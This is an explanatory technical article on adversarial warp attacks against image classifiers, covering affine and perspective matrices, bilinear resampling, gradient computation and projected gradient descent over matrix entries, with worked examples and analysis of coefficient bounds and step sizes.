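# Affine and perspective warp attacks on image classifiers

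## How a matrix warps an image

Affine and perspective warp attacks rotate, stretch, slant, shift or tilt a whole picture to make an image classifier mislabel it. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers, scores every label on a fixed list (such as "panda" or "stop sign") and predicts the label with the highest score. The attacker doesn't add noise or paint over anything. A small matrix, with six adjustable numbers for an affine warp or eight for a perspective warp, moves every pixel, and the attacker searches within set limits for numbers that make the prediction wrong.

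These attacks grew out of work on adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for test images with changes too faint to see that still alter a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still explains it that way, with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a seemingly identical copy that it mislabels. This definition is too narrow for warps, because a 10° tilt is easy to see but doesn't change the correct label. An adversarial example is therefore better defined here as an altered input that a classifier gets wrong although a person would still give it the original label.

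*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example by two conditions. The classifier must label the altered image $x'$ differently from the original $x$, and $x'$ must look similar to $x$. A program can check the first condition, but the second has no rigorous form because that would require a formal account of human perception. Most researchers therefore use a distance between pixel values instead, and accept $x'$ as similar whenever $\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, this distance is the largest change to any single pixel. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

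Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a warp changes an image's appearance. Take a 32×32 image whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1), and slide it one pixel to the left, filling the gap at the right edge with white. A column of 32 pixels changes from 0 to 1, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest value possible, and the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Yet the shifted image looks the same. Changing every pixel by 0.03 would give an $\ell_\infty$ distance of only 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.96. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plots both distances for a handwritten digit shifted by a few pixels. An ideal measure of similarity would stay close to zero for all of these shifts, but neither distance does.

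Raising $\varepsilon$ until the allowed region of pixel space includes the warped images doesn't help much. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that such a large region ignores the geometric constraints on a warp and includes far more images than a moving camera could produce. Researchers who study warps therefore limit the warp itself, for example to 30° of rotation, without limiting how much the pixel values change. Warps also occur without an attacker, whenever someone photographs the same thing from a slightly different position.

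### From rotation to the affine matrix

Let $(x, y)$ be a position in the image, measured from its centre. A rotation by the angle $\theta$ sends it to $(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$. Scaling multiplies $x$ by one factor and $y$ by another. Shear adds a multiple of $y$ to $x$, so each row slides sideways in proportion to its height and a square becomes a parallelogram. Each of these is a multiplication by a 2×2 matrix, which always leaves $(0,0)$ where it was. Translation moves $(0,0)$, so no 2×2 matrix can produce it.

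The standard way round this is to use homogeneous coordinates, in which a third number joins the other two. The point $(x, y)$ becomes $(x, y, 1)$, and a translation becomes a matrix like the others:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} x + t_x \\ y + t_y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Rotation, scaling and shear fit the same 3×3 format, with their four numbers in the upper left block and zeros elsewhere apart from a 1 in the corner. To apply several in a row, one multiplies their matrices. The order matters (a shift followed by a rotation ends somewhere else than the rotation followed by the shift), but the product always has the form

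$$A = \begin{bmatrix} a_{11} & a_{12} & a_{13} \\ a_{21} & a_{22} & a_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This is the affine matrix, with six free coefficients. Barbany Mayor builds them from two shifts $\delta_u, \delta_v$, a rotation $\theta$, a shear angle $\phi$ and two scales $s_u, s_v$. Column by column, the top two rows are

$$\binom{a_{11}}{a_{21}} = s_u\binom{\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}, \qquad \binom{a_{12}}{a_{22}} = s_v\binom{-\sin(\theta+\phi)}{\cos(\theta+\phi)}, \qquad \binom{a_{13}}{a_{23}} = \binom{\delta_u}{\delta_v}$$

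The first column of the matrix gives the position where a horizontal arrow of length 1 ends up, the second gives the same for a vertical arrow, and the third gives the new position of the image centre. The shear angle appears only in the second column, so it tilts the vertical arrow but not the horizontal one.

Any such matrix keeps parallel lines parallel because its upper left block changes a given direction in the same way everywhere in the image.

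An attacker can search over the six named quantities or directly over the six matrix entries. Sun, Li and Lin (2021) search over the entries in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*. They write the top two rows as those of the identity matrix (the matrix that changes nothing) plus six increments, and they limit the increments. The two choices allow different sets of warps. A limit on the angle is easy for a person to interpret, while a limit on the entries permits any mixture of rotation, scaling and shear that fits inside it.

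### The bottom row and perspective

So far the bottom row has been $(0, 0, 1)$ and the third coordinate has stayed at 1. Homogeneous coordinates allow other values, with the rule that $(x, y, w)$ stands for the point $(x/w, y/w)$. Put two new numbers $g$ and $h$ into the bottom row and the rule starts to matter:

$$x' = \frac{a_{11}x + a_{12}y + a_{13}}{gx + hy + 1}, \qquad y' = \frac{a_{21}x + a_{22}y + a_{23}}{gx + hy + 1}$$

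The denominator varies across the image. Dividing by it moves points towards the origin where it exceeds 1 and away from the origin where it is below 1. The result is a perspective warp, or homography, which makes the image look like a flat picture tilted in space. The matrix has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number scales the numerator and denominator equally and does not change the warp. One can therefore set the corner entry to 1, which leaves eight free coefficients.

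Affine and perspective warps both keep straight lines straight. MIT's textbook chapter *Homographies* gives a short proof: a line is the set of points $p$ with $l^\top p = 0$ for a fixed vector $l$, and substituting $p = H^{-1}p'$ gives $(H^{-\top}l)^\top p' = 0$, which is also the equation of a line. Affine warps also keep parallel lines parallel, but perspective warps may not. In homogeneous coordinates, all lines with direction $(d_x, d_y)$ meet at $(d_x, d_y, 0)$, a point "at infinity" that has no position in the plane because finding one would require dividing by zero. An affine matrix keeps the last coordinate zero, so the lines stay parallel. A perspective matrix changes it to $g d_x + h d_y$, and if this isn't zero, the lines meet at an ordinary point, like railway tracks at the horizon.

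A homography exactly relates two photographs if the camera only rotates between them or if the scene is flat. It can reproduce a new view of a road sign, but not of a dog once the camera moves sideways, because near parts of the dog shift more than far parts and some hidden fur comes into view. Affine warps simplify further by keeping parallel lines parallel. Brown notes in *Planar Geometry*, a University of Washington lecture, that this holds in a photograph if the differences in depth within the scene are small compared with its distance from the camera.

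Brown also reproduces a table that ranks the common warps. Each warp preserves the property listed in its row and those in all the rows below.

| Warp | Free coefficients | Property kept |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | orientation |
| Rotation and translation | 3 | lengths |
| The same with uniform scaling | 4 | angles |
| Affine | 6 | parallel lines |
| Perspective | 8 | straight lines |

The number of coefficients determines how many pairs of points are needed to specify a warp. Mapping a point $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_1', y_1')$ gives two equations, $a_{11}x_1 + a_{12}y_1 + a_{13} = x_1'$ and its counterpart for $y_1'$. Three such pairs give six equations for the six affine unknowns, and the system has exactly one solution unless the three starting points lie on one line. An affine warp can therefore map any triangle to any other triangle. For a perspective warp, multiplying both sides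 by the denominator makes the equations linear in the eight unknowns. Four pairs are then enough, provided no three of the points lie on one line, so a perspective warp can turn a square into any convex quadrilateral.

A perspective warp can also be specified by where it moves the four corners of the image. The eight corner displacements, two per corner, carry the same information as the eight matrix entries and are much easier to picture. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) moves each corner to a random position in a box around it and solves for the matrix. It uses these warps to help craft pixel perturbations, not as the attack itself.

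### Filling in the pixels

An image is a grid of pixels, and a matrix rarely moves them exactly onto grid positions. MIT CSAIL's *Warping and resampling*, a chapter on computational photography, explains why the obvious procedure, writing each input pixel's colour at its computed destination, goes wrong. Some output pixels receive no colour and stay as holes where the warp stretches the image, and several input pixels land on the same output pixel where it squeezes the image.

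Inverse warping loops over the output pixels instead of the input pixels. For each output pixel, the program uses the inverse map to find the corresponding point in the input and copies the colour there, so every output pixel gets exactly one value.

The place it comes from usually lies between pixels, so the program has to blend. In bilinear interpolation the value at $(x, y)$, now measured in columns and rows, is

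$$V = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0, 1 - |x - m|)\,\max(0, 1 - |y - n|)$$

where $U_{nm}$ is the input pixel in row $n$ and column $m$. The formula runs over the whole image, but at most four terms differ from zero, those of the four surrounding pixels, and nearer ones weigh more. For a colour image the program repeats this for each colour channel with the same positions.

Some output pixels come from outside the input image. For example, a square image rotated by 10° no longer covers the corners of its original frame. The program fills these areas using a padding rule, which can be black, a repeat of the border pixels, or a mirror image. Black is the default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, according to the manual page for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, and both Engstrom and colleagues and Barbany Mayor use it. Black padding is invisible on handwritten digits with a black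 background, but on a photograph it adds dark wedges, and bilinear blending also softens fine detail a little. A classifier that fails on a warped photograph may therefore be failing partly because of the wedges or the blur, so any description of an attack should state the padding used.

A second choice is the direction in which the matrix maps positions. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) map output positions to input positions, so the matrix needs no inversion. Engstrom and colleagues and Barbany Mayor map input to output. The choice doesn't affect a rotation range of 30° either way, because the inverse of a rotation is an equal rotation back, but it does affect scaling. Barbany Mayor allows scale factors from 0.6 to 1.4. In an output-to-input matrix, the same numbers would scale the image to between 0.71 and 1.67 times its size.

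### One pixel worked by hand

Take a 32×32 image with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 31, and follow the output pixel in column 27, row 19. Its centre lies 11.5 pixels to the right of the image centre and 3.5 pixels below it. Jaderberg and colleagues use coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, whatever its size. If −1 and 1 stand for the outer edges, one unit is 16 pixels and the pixel sits at $(0.7188, 0.2188)$. (The manual for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.affine_grid* offers a second convention, in which −1 and 1 are the centres of the corner pixels; one unit would then be 15.5 pixels.)

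For a rotation by 10° the cosine is 0.9848 and the sine 0.1736. The pixel takes its colour from

$$x = 0.9848 \times 0.7188 - 0.1736 \times 0.2188 = 0.670$$
$$y = 0.1736 \times 0.7188 + 0.9848 \times 0.2188 = 0.340$$

which is column 26.218, row 20.944. That is 2.1 pixels away from where it started. A corner of the image moves by 3.9 pixels under the same rotation, and the pixels next to the centre by about a tenth of a pixel. About 74% of the blend comes from the pixel in column 26, row 21, about 21% from column 27 in the same row, and about 6% from the two pixels above them.

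Without the rotation, we start again from the identity matrix and change only the bottom-left entry $g$, from 0 to 0.1. The denominator for our pixel is now $1 + 0.1 \times 0.7188 = 1.0719$, so its colour comes from $(0.7188/1.0719,\; 0.2188/1.0719) = (0.6706, 0.2041)$, about 0.8 pixels nearer to the centre. For the mirror-image pixel in column 4, the denominator is 0.9281 and the source lies 0.9 pixels further out. The right side of the picture grows and the left side shrinks, as if the right edge had swung towards the viewer. The leftmost column turns black because its source positions lie outside the input.

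The effect of an entry depends on its position in the matrix as well as its size. A value of 0.1 moves the whole image by 1.6 pixels in a translation entry, but in the bottom row it moves our pixel half as far and leaves the centre in place. The 10° rotation changes two entries by 0.17 and two others by 0.015. Units matter as much as position. If coordinates were counted in pixels from the centre, the same tilt would need a bottom-row entry of 0.1/16, or 0.00625.

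### Why the attacker can use gradients

Jaderberg and colleagues wanted a network to learn to straighten and crop its own inputs. For this, they needed to know how a small change in each matrix entry affects the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. An attacker also needs to know this, but keeps the network fixed and adjusts the matrix to raise the loss.

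Suppose that in the rotation example column 26 is white and column 27 black. The blended value at column 26.218 is then 0.782, and it falls by 0.1 for every tenth of a pixel that the source moves to the right. Raising the horizontal translation entry by 0.01 moves the source by 0.16 pixels and lowers the value by 0.16. Raising the top-left entry by 0.01 moves it by $0.01 \times 0.7188 \times 16 = 0.115$ pixels, with a matching drop. The output is a continuous function of the entries, with a slope that one can compute. For the top-left entry the slope of the loss $L$ is

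$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{11}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i^{s}}\,x_i^{t}$$

where $i$ runs over the output pixels, $x_i^t$ is the pixel's own horizontal position and $x_i^s$ the position it draws on, both in the same units. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, supplies the first factor, and the interpolation formula supplies the second. For the other two entries in the top row only the last factor changes, to $y_i^t$ or to 1. The entries in the second row move the source vertically, so for them the middle factor becomes $\partial V_i / \partial y_i^{s}$. The bottom-left entry moves the source in both directions, and its slope adds up a horizontal term, with $-x_i^t x_i^s / w_i$ as the last factor, and a vertical one, with $-x_i^t y_i^s / w_i$, where $w_i$ is the denominator at that pixel. Jaderberg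 and colleagues accordingly allow an eight-parameter projective version of their module alongside the affine one.

The function has a kink wherever a source position crosses a row or column of pixel centres, and there the program uses the slope from one side. Copying the nearest pixel instead of blending would be worse, because the output would stay constant under tiny changes and then jump. The slope would be zero almost everywhere, which would give a gradient search over the matrix entries no direction. Even with blending, each slope reflects only the four pixels around the current source position, while a rotation of 10° moves the outer parts of a small image by several pixels.

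### Global and local attacks

A global attack applies the same matrix to every pixel of the image. In *Image Warping*, a University of Toronto lecture, Guerzhoy likewise describes a global warp as a map that is the same for every point and is specified by a few numbers. An affine warp needs six numbers and a perspective warp needs eight, however large the image is.

A local attack, such as the one in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), gives each pixel its own displacement vector. The set of vectors is called a flow field. For a 32×32 image, the attacker has to choose 1,024 vectors, or 2,048 numbers.

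## Projected gradient descent on the matrix entries

An affine warp gives the attacker only six numbers to choose, so an obvious plan is to treat the network's loss as a function of those numbers and climb it. Sun and colleagues do this in a version short enough to follow from start to finish. They write the top two rows of the matrix as

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + E, \qquad E = \begin{bmatrix} e_{11} & e_{12} & e_{13} \\ e_{21} & e_{22} & e_{23} \end{bmatrix}$$

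so that $E = 0$ leaves the image alone. The matrix maps output positions to source positions, in coordinates from −1 to 1. The attack then looks for

$$\max_{E}\; L(x_E, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |e_{jk}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every entry,}$$

where $x_E$ is the warped image, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the coefficient bound. The attacker needs full access to the network, because the search uses the slope of its loss.

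### The loss

The loss is the cross-entropy, $L = \log \sum_j \exp(f_j) - f_y$, where $f_j$ is the network's score for label $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. This equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose there are three labels and the scores are 5 for "stop sign" (correct), 3 for "speed limit" and 0 for "tree". Then $p_y$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A warp that changes the scores to 3.5, 3.8 and 0 raises the loss to 0.87 and changes the prediction to "speed limit".

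A high loss usually, but not always, means a wrong label. With ten labels, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct prediction, since the correct label then has more than half of the probability. The prediction can be right or wrong between that value and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and is always wrong above it. Barbany Mayor therefore ranks any warp that produces a wrong label above any warp that doesn't, and compares losses only to break ties.

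An attacker could also maximize the gap between the best wrong score and the correct one, which seems closer to the real goal. Sun and colleagues prove that the gradient of a smooth version of this gap, $\log\sum_{j \ne y}\exp(f_j) - f_y$, points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient and differs from it only by the factor $1 - p_y$. Their proof concerns flow fields, but it also covers the matrix because no step depends on which parameters control the warp. The factor makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny when the network is confident in the correct class, but this doesn't affect the attack below, which uses only the gradient's signs.

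### The gradient as a sum over pixels

The slope formula for a single entry extends to all six entries at once. Let $p_i = (x_i, y_i, 1)^\top$ be the position of output pixel $i$, and let the column vector $q_i$, the push at that pixel, hold the rate at which the loss rises as the source position moves right and the rate at which it rises as the position moves down. For a colour image, each rate is a sum over the channels.

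Each slope adds up the pushes multiplied by $x_i$, $y_i$ or 1, with the horizontal pushes for the first row of $E$ and the vertical ones for the second. In matrix form this is

$$G = \sum_i q_i\, p_i^\top$$

a 2×3 matrix with one slope for each entry of $E$.

The same multipliers occur wherever a program fits a warp using gradients. A table in the textbook chapter *2D and 3D feature-based alignment* gives $x$, $y$ and 1 as the derivatives of an affine warp written as the identity plus increments. Baker, Datta and Kanade (2006) use the corresponding products in *Parameterizing Homographies* to align two photographs. Their goal is to reduce the difference between two images, while the attack's is to raise a classifier's loss, but the gradient with respect to the matrix has the same structure.

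Take a case in which only three pixels have any push:

| Pixel position | Push to the right | Push down |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The sum is

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 0.05 & -0.40 & -0.70 \\ 0.50 & 0.05 & 0.30 \end{bmatrix}$$

The last column adds up the pushes and gives the slope for shifting the picture. The other columns weight the pushes by position. A small rotation raises $e_{21}$ and lowers $e_{12}$ by the same amount, so its slope is $0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90$ per radian. This slope is a torque, and it is large because the three pushes mostly point the same way round the centre. Uniform scaling raises both $e_{11}$ and $e_{22}$, and its slope is only 0.10, so the network in this example is sensitive to rotation but hardly at all to size.

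### One step and the return to the allowed set

If the loss were exactly linear in $E$, each entry would contribute $G_{jk} e_{jk}$ to it. The attacker would then maximize the loss within the bound by setting each entry to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, whichever has the same sign as its slope $G_{jk}$. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that applies this rule to pixel values.

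Real losses bend, so it pays to take many small steps and recompute the slope each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on pixel values in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. After each step the attack "projects", which means that it replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For the matrix, the allowed set is a box with the same limit for every entry. The nearest point in a box is easy to compute: cut each entry that is too large back to the limit and leave the others alone. Sun and colleagues' update is therefore

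$$E \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(E + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(G)\big)$$

with step size $\alpha$. The whole attack fits in a few lines:

```
input: image x, correct label y, classifier f,
       bound ε, step size α, number of steps T

E ← 2×3 matrix of zeros
repeat T times:
    for each output pixel i at p_i = (x_i, y_i, 1):
        s_i ← (I + E) p_i              # source position
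        V_i ← bilinear blend of x around s_i
    L ← cross-entropy of f(V) for label y
    for each output pixel i:
        q_i ← slope of L with respect to s_i
    G ← sum over i of q_i p_iᵀ
    E ← E + α · sign(G)
    E ← clip every entry of E to [−ε, ε]
return x warped by I + E
```

Here $I$ is the top two rows of the identity matrix. In PyTorch, *affine_grid* computes the source positions, *grid_sample* does the blending, and automatic differentiation returns $G$. Each round warps the original image, because repeatedly warping the previous round's output would build up blur from interpolation.

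If the search starts at $E = 0$, every source position lies exactly on a pixel centre, where the blended value has a kink, so the program uses the slope from one side only. Starting at a random point inside the box avoids this small drawback and also lets the attacker repeat the search from several places.

In the three-pixel example, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the first step gives

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1.05 & -0.05 & -0.05 \\ 0.05 & 1.05 & 0.05 \end{bmatrix}$$

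which turns the picture by 2.7°, shifts it by about 0.8 pixels along each axis (on a 32-pixel image) and shrinks it by about 5%. The shrinking is a side effect of taking signs. The slopes of the two diagonal entries were at most an eighth of those for the two off-diagonal entries, yet all four moved by the same 0.05. Unless a slope is exactly zero, the first step from the unwarped image always lands on one of $2^6 = 64$ matrices, and none of them is a pure rotation or a pure shift. Later steps can undo an unwanted change once its slope reverses.

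### How far the slope can be trusted

If the loss were linear, this step would raise it by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute slopes, or 0.10. But the lower left corner of the output now takes its colour from a point 2.4 pixels further left, and the initial slope reflected only the pixels next to the original point. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argues that bilinear blending gives slopes that capture little of the large-scale effect of changing a warp parameter, especially if the output has a lower resolution than the input.

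Jiang and colleagues replace the slope at each output pixel with one estimated from a wider area. Their program reads the image at eight random positions nearby, fits a plane to the values by least squares and uses the tilt of that plane. In their image-alignment tests, the search converged from starting points further from the correct alignment. With this method, a classifier with a built-in warping module made 14.6% fewer errors, even when no resolution was lost. An attacker could use the same sampler, but they tested it on alignment and training, not on attacks.

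Gradients are a much better guide for pixel perturbations than for warps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range without outliers, although the perturbations lay far apart. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their experiments involved hundreds or thousands of pixel values, each of which could change only slightly. The results don't carry over to a handful of geometric parameters with large effects, and Engstrom and colleagues found gradient search unreliable for rotations and shifts.

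### Adding the two perspective entries

For a perspective warp the attacker also adjusts the bottom-row entries $g$ and $h$, with the corner entry fixed at 1. The source position is now the affine result divided by $w_i = g x_i + h y_i + 1$. The six slopes from before keep their form, except that each pixel's contribution is divided by $w_i$. In terms of the pushes, the slope for $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -\sum_i \frac{(q_i \cdot s_i)\,x_i}{w_i} $$

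where $s_i$ is the source position; the slope for $h$ has $y_i$ in place of $x_i$. The product $q_i \cdot s_i$ measures how far the push points away from the centre. Since $g$ moves source positions inwards on one side of the picture and outwards on the other, its slope compares the outward pushes on the two sides.

The denominator needs care. Every pixel has $|x_i| \le 1$ and $|y_i| \le 1$, so

$$|g x_i + h y_i| \le |g||x_i| + |h||y_i| \le |g| + |h|$$

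If $|g| + |h| < 1$, the denominator $w_i$ is at least $1 - |g| - |h|$, so it is positive at every pixel. If the sum is exactly 1, the denominator reaches zero at a corner of the image. If the sum exceeds 1, the denominator is zero along a line across the image. Source positions go to infinity as output pixels approach this line and return from the opposite side after the pixels cross it, so part of the output shows the scene as if from behind the camera.

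If both entries have the same limit, any limit below 0.5 keeps the denominator positive. A limit of 0.1 keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2. On a 32-pixel image, a corner's source position can then move outwards by up to 4 pixels along each axis, or inwards by up to 2.7.

Extending the attack to perspective warps takes slightly more code than adding two matrix entries, because PyTorch's *affine_grid* accepts only 2×3 matrices for 2D images. The attacker has to compute the source positions directly and pass them to *grid_sample*. That function treats an undefined position, such as the result of 0/0, as −1, the edge of the image, so a bad denominator can produce a strange image without raising an error.

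### What a coefficient bound allows

A bound of 0.05 sounds tiny, but its meaning depends on the pixel. On a 32-pixel image one unit of the coordinates is 16 pixels, and the horizontal displacement of a source position is

$$16\,(e_{11}x + e_{12}y + e_{13}) \text{ pixels}$$

At the centre, only $e_{13}$ contributes to the horizontal shift, which is at most $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$ pixels. At a corner, all three terms can add up, giving $16 \times 0.15 = 2.4$ pixels. The same limits apply vertically, so a corner can move up to 3.4 pixels diagonally. A rotation by $\theta$ needs off-diagonal entries of $\pm\sin\theta$, and $\sin\theta \le 0.05$ allows angles up to about 2.9°. The diagonal entries change by only 0.001 at that angle, so they don't restrict the rotation further.

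These coordinates scale with the image size, so a given bound allows the same shift as a percentage of image width at any resolution. A bound of 0.05 lets the centre move by 2.5% of the width, which is 5.6 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

A 30° rotation needs off-diagonal entries of 0.5 and diagonal entries of 0.866. The box must therefore have a half-width of 0.5 to include it, and then it also includes much else:

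- shifts of 8 pixels on a 32-pixel image, a quarter of its width
- a shear that slants vertical lines by 26.6°
- magnification to twice the original size, or shrinking to two thirds of it
- the matrix whose four left-hand entries are all 0.5.

With that last matrix, every output pixel takes its colour from a point on one diagonal of the input, so the image becomes an unrecognisable pattern of stripes.

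The determinant of the left 2×2 block shows when this can happen. It measures the area of the region that the output draws on, relative to the original. Zero means that the region has collapsed to a line or a point, and a negative value means that the output is a mirror image. Over the whole box its smallest value is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

Below $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no warp in the box can collapse the picture to a line or point, or mirror it. Above 0.5, both are possible. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the block can be all zeros, in which case every output pixel samples the same source point and the picture becomes a single colour.

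Sun and colleagues use both smaller and larger bounds than 0.5. On MNIST, a set of 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they set $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. This allows shifts of 4.2 pixels and rotations of 17.5°, and an entry can hit the bound after three steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, they set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. They run at most 15 steps, so no entry can change by more than 0.75 and the bound never takes effect. The real limit is the number of steps, which Sun and colleagues vary on purpose to control the strength of the attack:

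| Steps on CIFAR-10 | Largest change to an entry | Largest shift | Largest rotation | Largest corner movement per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.4 pixels | about 9° | 7.2 pixels |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 pixels | about 14° | 12 pixels |
| 10 | 0.50 | 8 pixels | 30° | 24 pixels |
| 15 | 0.75 | 12 pixels | about 49° | 36 pixels |

The last row includes mirror images and pictures moved largely out of the frame. On Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs, the step size is 0.1, so ten steps are enough to reach the flat colour. The bound allows these extremes, although the attack follows the signs of the gradient and may never reach them. An unrecognisable picture is not an adversarial example, even if the classifier gets it wrong. The accuracies that Sun and colleagues measure after 10 or 15 steps are therefore harder to interpret than those after three.

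### Limits on angles, shifts and scales

The alternative is to compute the matrix from quantities that a person can picture, and to limit those instead. Barbany Mayor allows shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, rotations of up to 30°, shear angles of up to 20° and scale factors from 0.6 to 1.4 along each axis. Barbany Mayor sets these limits by hand, aiming for a person to still see the original label even at the extremes.

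The resulting set of matrices has a very different shape from the coefficient box. With Barbany Mayor's formula for the entries, the determinant of the 2×2 block simplifies to

$$s_u s_v \cos\phi$$

because the rotation angle cancels. Its smallest value is $0.6 \times 0.6 \times \cos 20° \approx 0.34$, so no combination of the allowed values can flatten or mirror the picture. Yet single entries get large. The upper middle one is $-s_v\sin(\theta + \phi)$, which reaches $1.4 \times \sin 50° \approx 1.07$ in size. A coefficient box wide enough to include all these warps would need a bound of 1.07, and such a box also includes the flat colour.

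The mismatch arises because the four entries of a rotation matrix depend on one another. As the angle grows, the off-diagonal entries must move away from zero in opposite directions while the diagonal entries shrink by equal amounts. Setting the off-diagonals to ±0.5 and leaving the diagonal at 1 gives a turn of 26.6° combined with a 12% change of scale. A box bounds each entry independently, so a box that contains the curve of rotations also contains a large region around it.

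Limits on named quantities, such as rotation and shear, also form a box, so an attacker can push every quantity to its limit at once. For example, the attacker can combine 30° of rotation with 20° of shear while squeezing the picture to 0.6 of its width and stretching it to 1.4 of its height. Each change may be harmless alone, but the combination is much harder to read. Tighter limits on combinations would help, but clipping each number separately would no longer be enough to enforce them.

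Barbany Mayor also has to re-centre the warp. Rows and columns in image arrays are usually numbered from the top left corner, so applying a rotation matrix to these indices turns the picture about that corner. In a 28×28 image, the centre lies 14 pixels right and 14 down. A 30° turn about the corner moves it to about (5.1, 19.1), an unintended shift of more than 10 pixels. The fix is to make the rotation, scaling and shear each keep the central pixel fixed, and to apply the intended shift separately. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem because their coordinates have the origin at the centre.

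Gradient search also works on named parameters, such as the rotation angle. The slope for the angle is the sum of the six slopes in $G$, each multiplied by the rate at which its entry changes with the angle. Engstrom and colleagues search over one angle and two shifts, taking 200 steps of 0.01 times each parameter's range. If the angle ranges from −30° to 30°, one step is 0.6°, which moves the corner of a 32-pixel image by about a quarter of a pixel. For the shifts, a step is 0.06 pixels. These steps are short enough for a bilinear slope to be informative, whereas one of Sun and colleagues' steps can move a corner by 2.4 pixels.

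### Step sizes for different entries

A sign step adds the same $\alpha$ to every entry it raises, however much or little that entry moves the picture. How much it does depends on the coordinates. For a small change $t$, a translation entry moves every source position by $t$. A linear entry (one of the four in the left block) moves it by $t$ times $x$ or $y$. The perspective entry $g$ moves it by roughly $t x$ times its distance from the centre, because the division acts on both coordinates. Averaging the squared movement over the image and taking the root gives the typical movement in pixels per unit of each entry:

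| Coordinates | Translation | Linear | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, 32-pixel image | 16 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Pixels from the centre, 32-pixel image | 1 | 9.2 | 143 |
| Pixels from the centre, 224-pixel image | 1 | 65 | about 7,000 |

A single step size for all matrix entries can't work in pixel coordinates, because a step that shifts a 224-pixel image by a tenth of a pixel in a translation entry would severely distort it in a perspective entry. Using coordinates from −1 to 1 removes most of this imbalance, but the linear and perspective steps should still be about 1.7 and 1.8 times the translation step to produce equal movement.

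Researchers training networks to estimate the homography between two photographs met the same difficulty. DeTone, Malisiewicz and Rabinovich (2016) note in *Deep Image Homography Estimation* that the matrix mixes rotational and translational terms, which are hard to balance during optimisation. *Unsupervised Deep Homography* (2017) adds that the large differences in magnitude between entries make it difficult to keep the matrix invertible. *Analyzing the Domain Shift Immunity of Deep Homography Estimation* (2023) also attributes unbalanced training to the mixed scales.

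The choice of units has its full effect on this attack, although Baker and colleagues found that changing the units of the parameters had no significant effect on how well their program aligned images. Their program uses a Gauss-Newton method, which divides each slope by an estimate of the curvature. If a change of units makes a parameter's effect ten times as large, the method automatically takes a step a tenth as large. A sign step makes no such correction and also discards the size of the slope.

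The bounds are another reason for separate step sizes. Suppose the attacker allows 0.19 for translation (3 pixels on a 32-pixel image), 0.5 for the linear entries and 0.1 for perspective. With a common step of 0.05, the perspective entries can reach their limit in two steps and the translation entries in four, while the linear entries need ten. Some entries would then move back and forth between their limits for most of the search. Steps proportional to each range, as Engstrom and colleagues use, let all entries cover their ranges at the same rate.

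For perspective warps, an attacker can avoid most of this balancing by searching over the displacements of the four corners, because all eight numbers are then in pixels and move the picture by similar amounts. DeTone and colleagues limit each displacement to a quarter of the side length when they generate training images. Below this limit, the four corners always form a convex shape, while at exactly a quarter, three of them can fall on one line. If every coordinate of every corner of a unit square changes by at most $d$, the signed area spanned by the two sides that meet at any corner is at least $(1 - 2d)^2 - (2d)^2 = 1 - 4d$, which is positive when $d < 1/4$.

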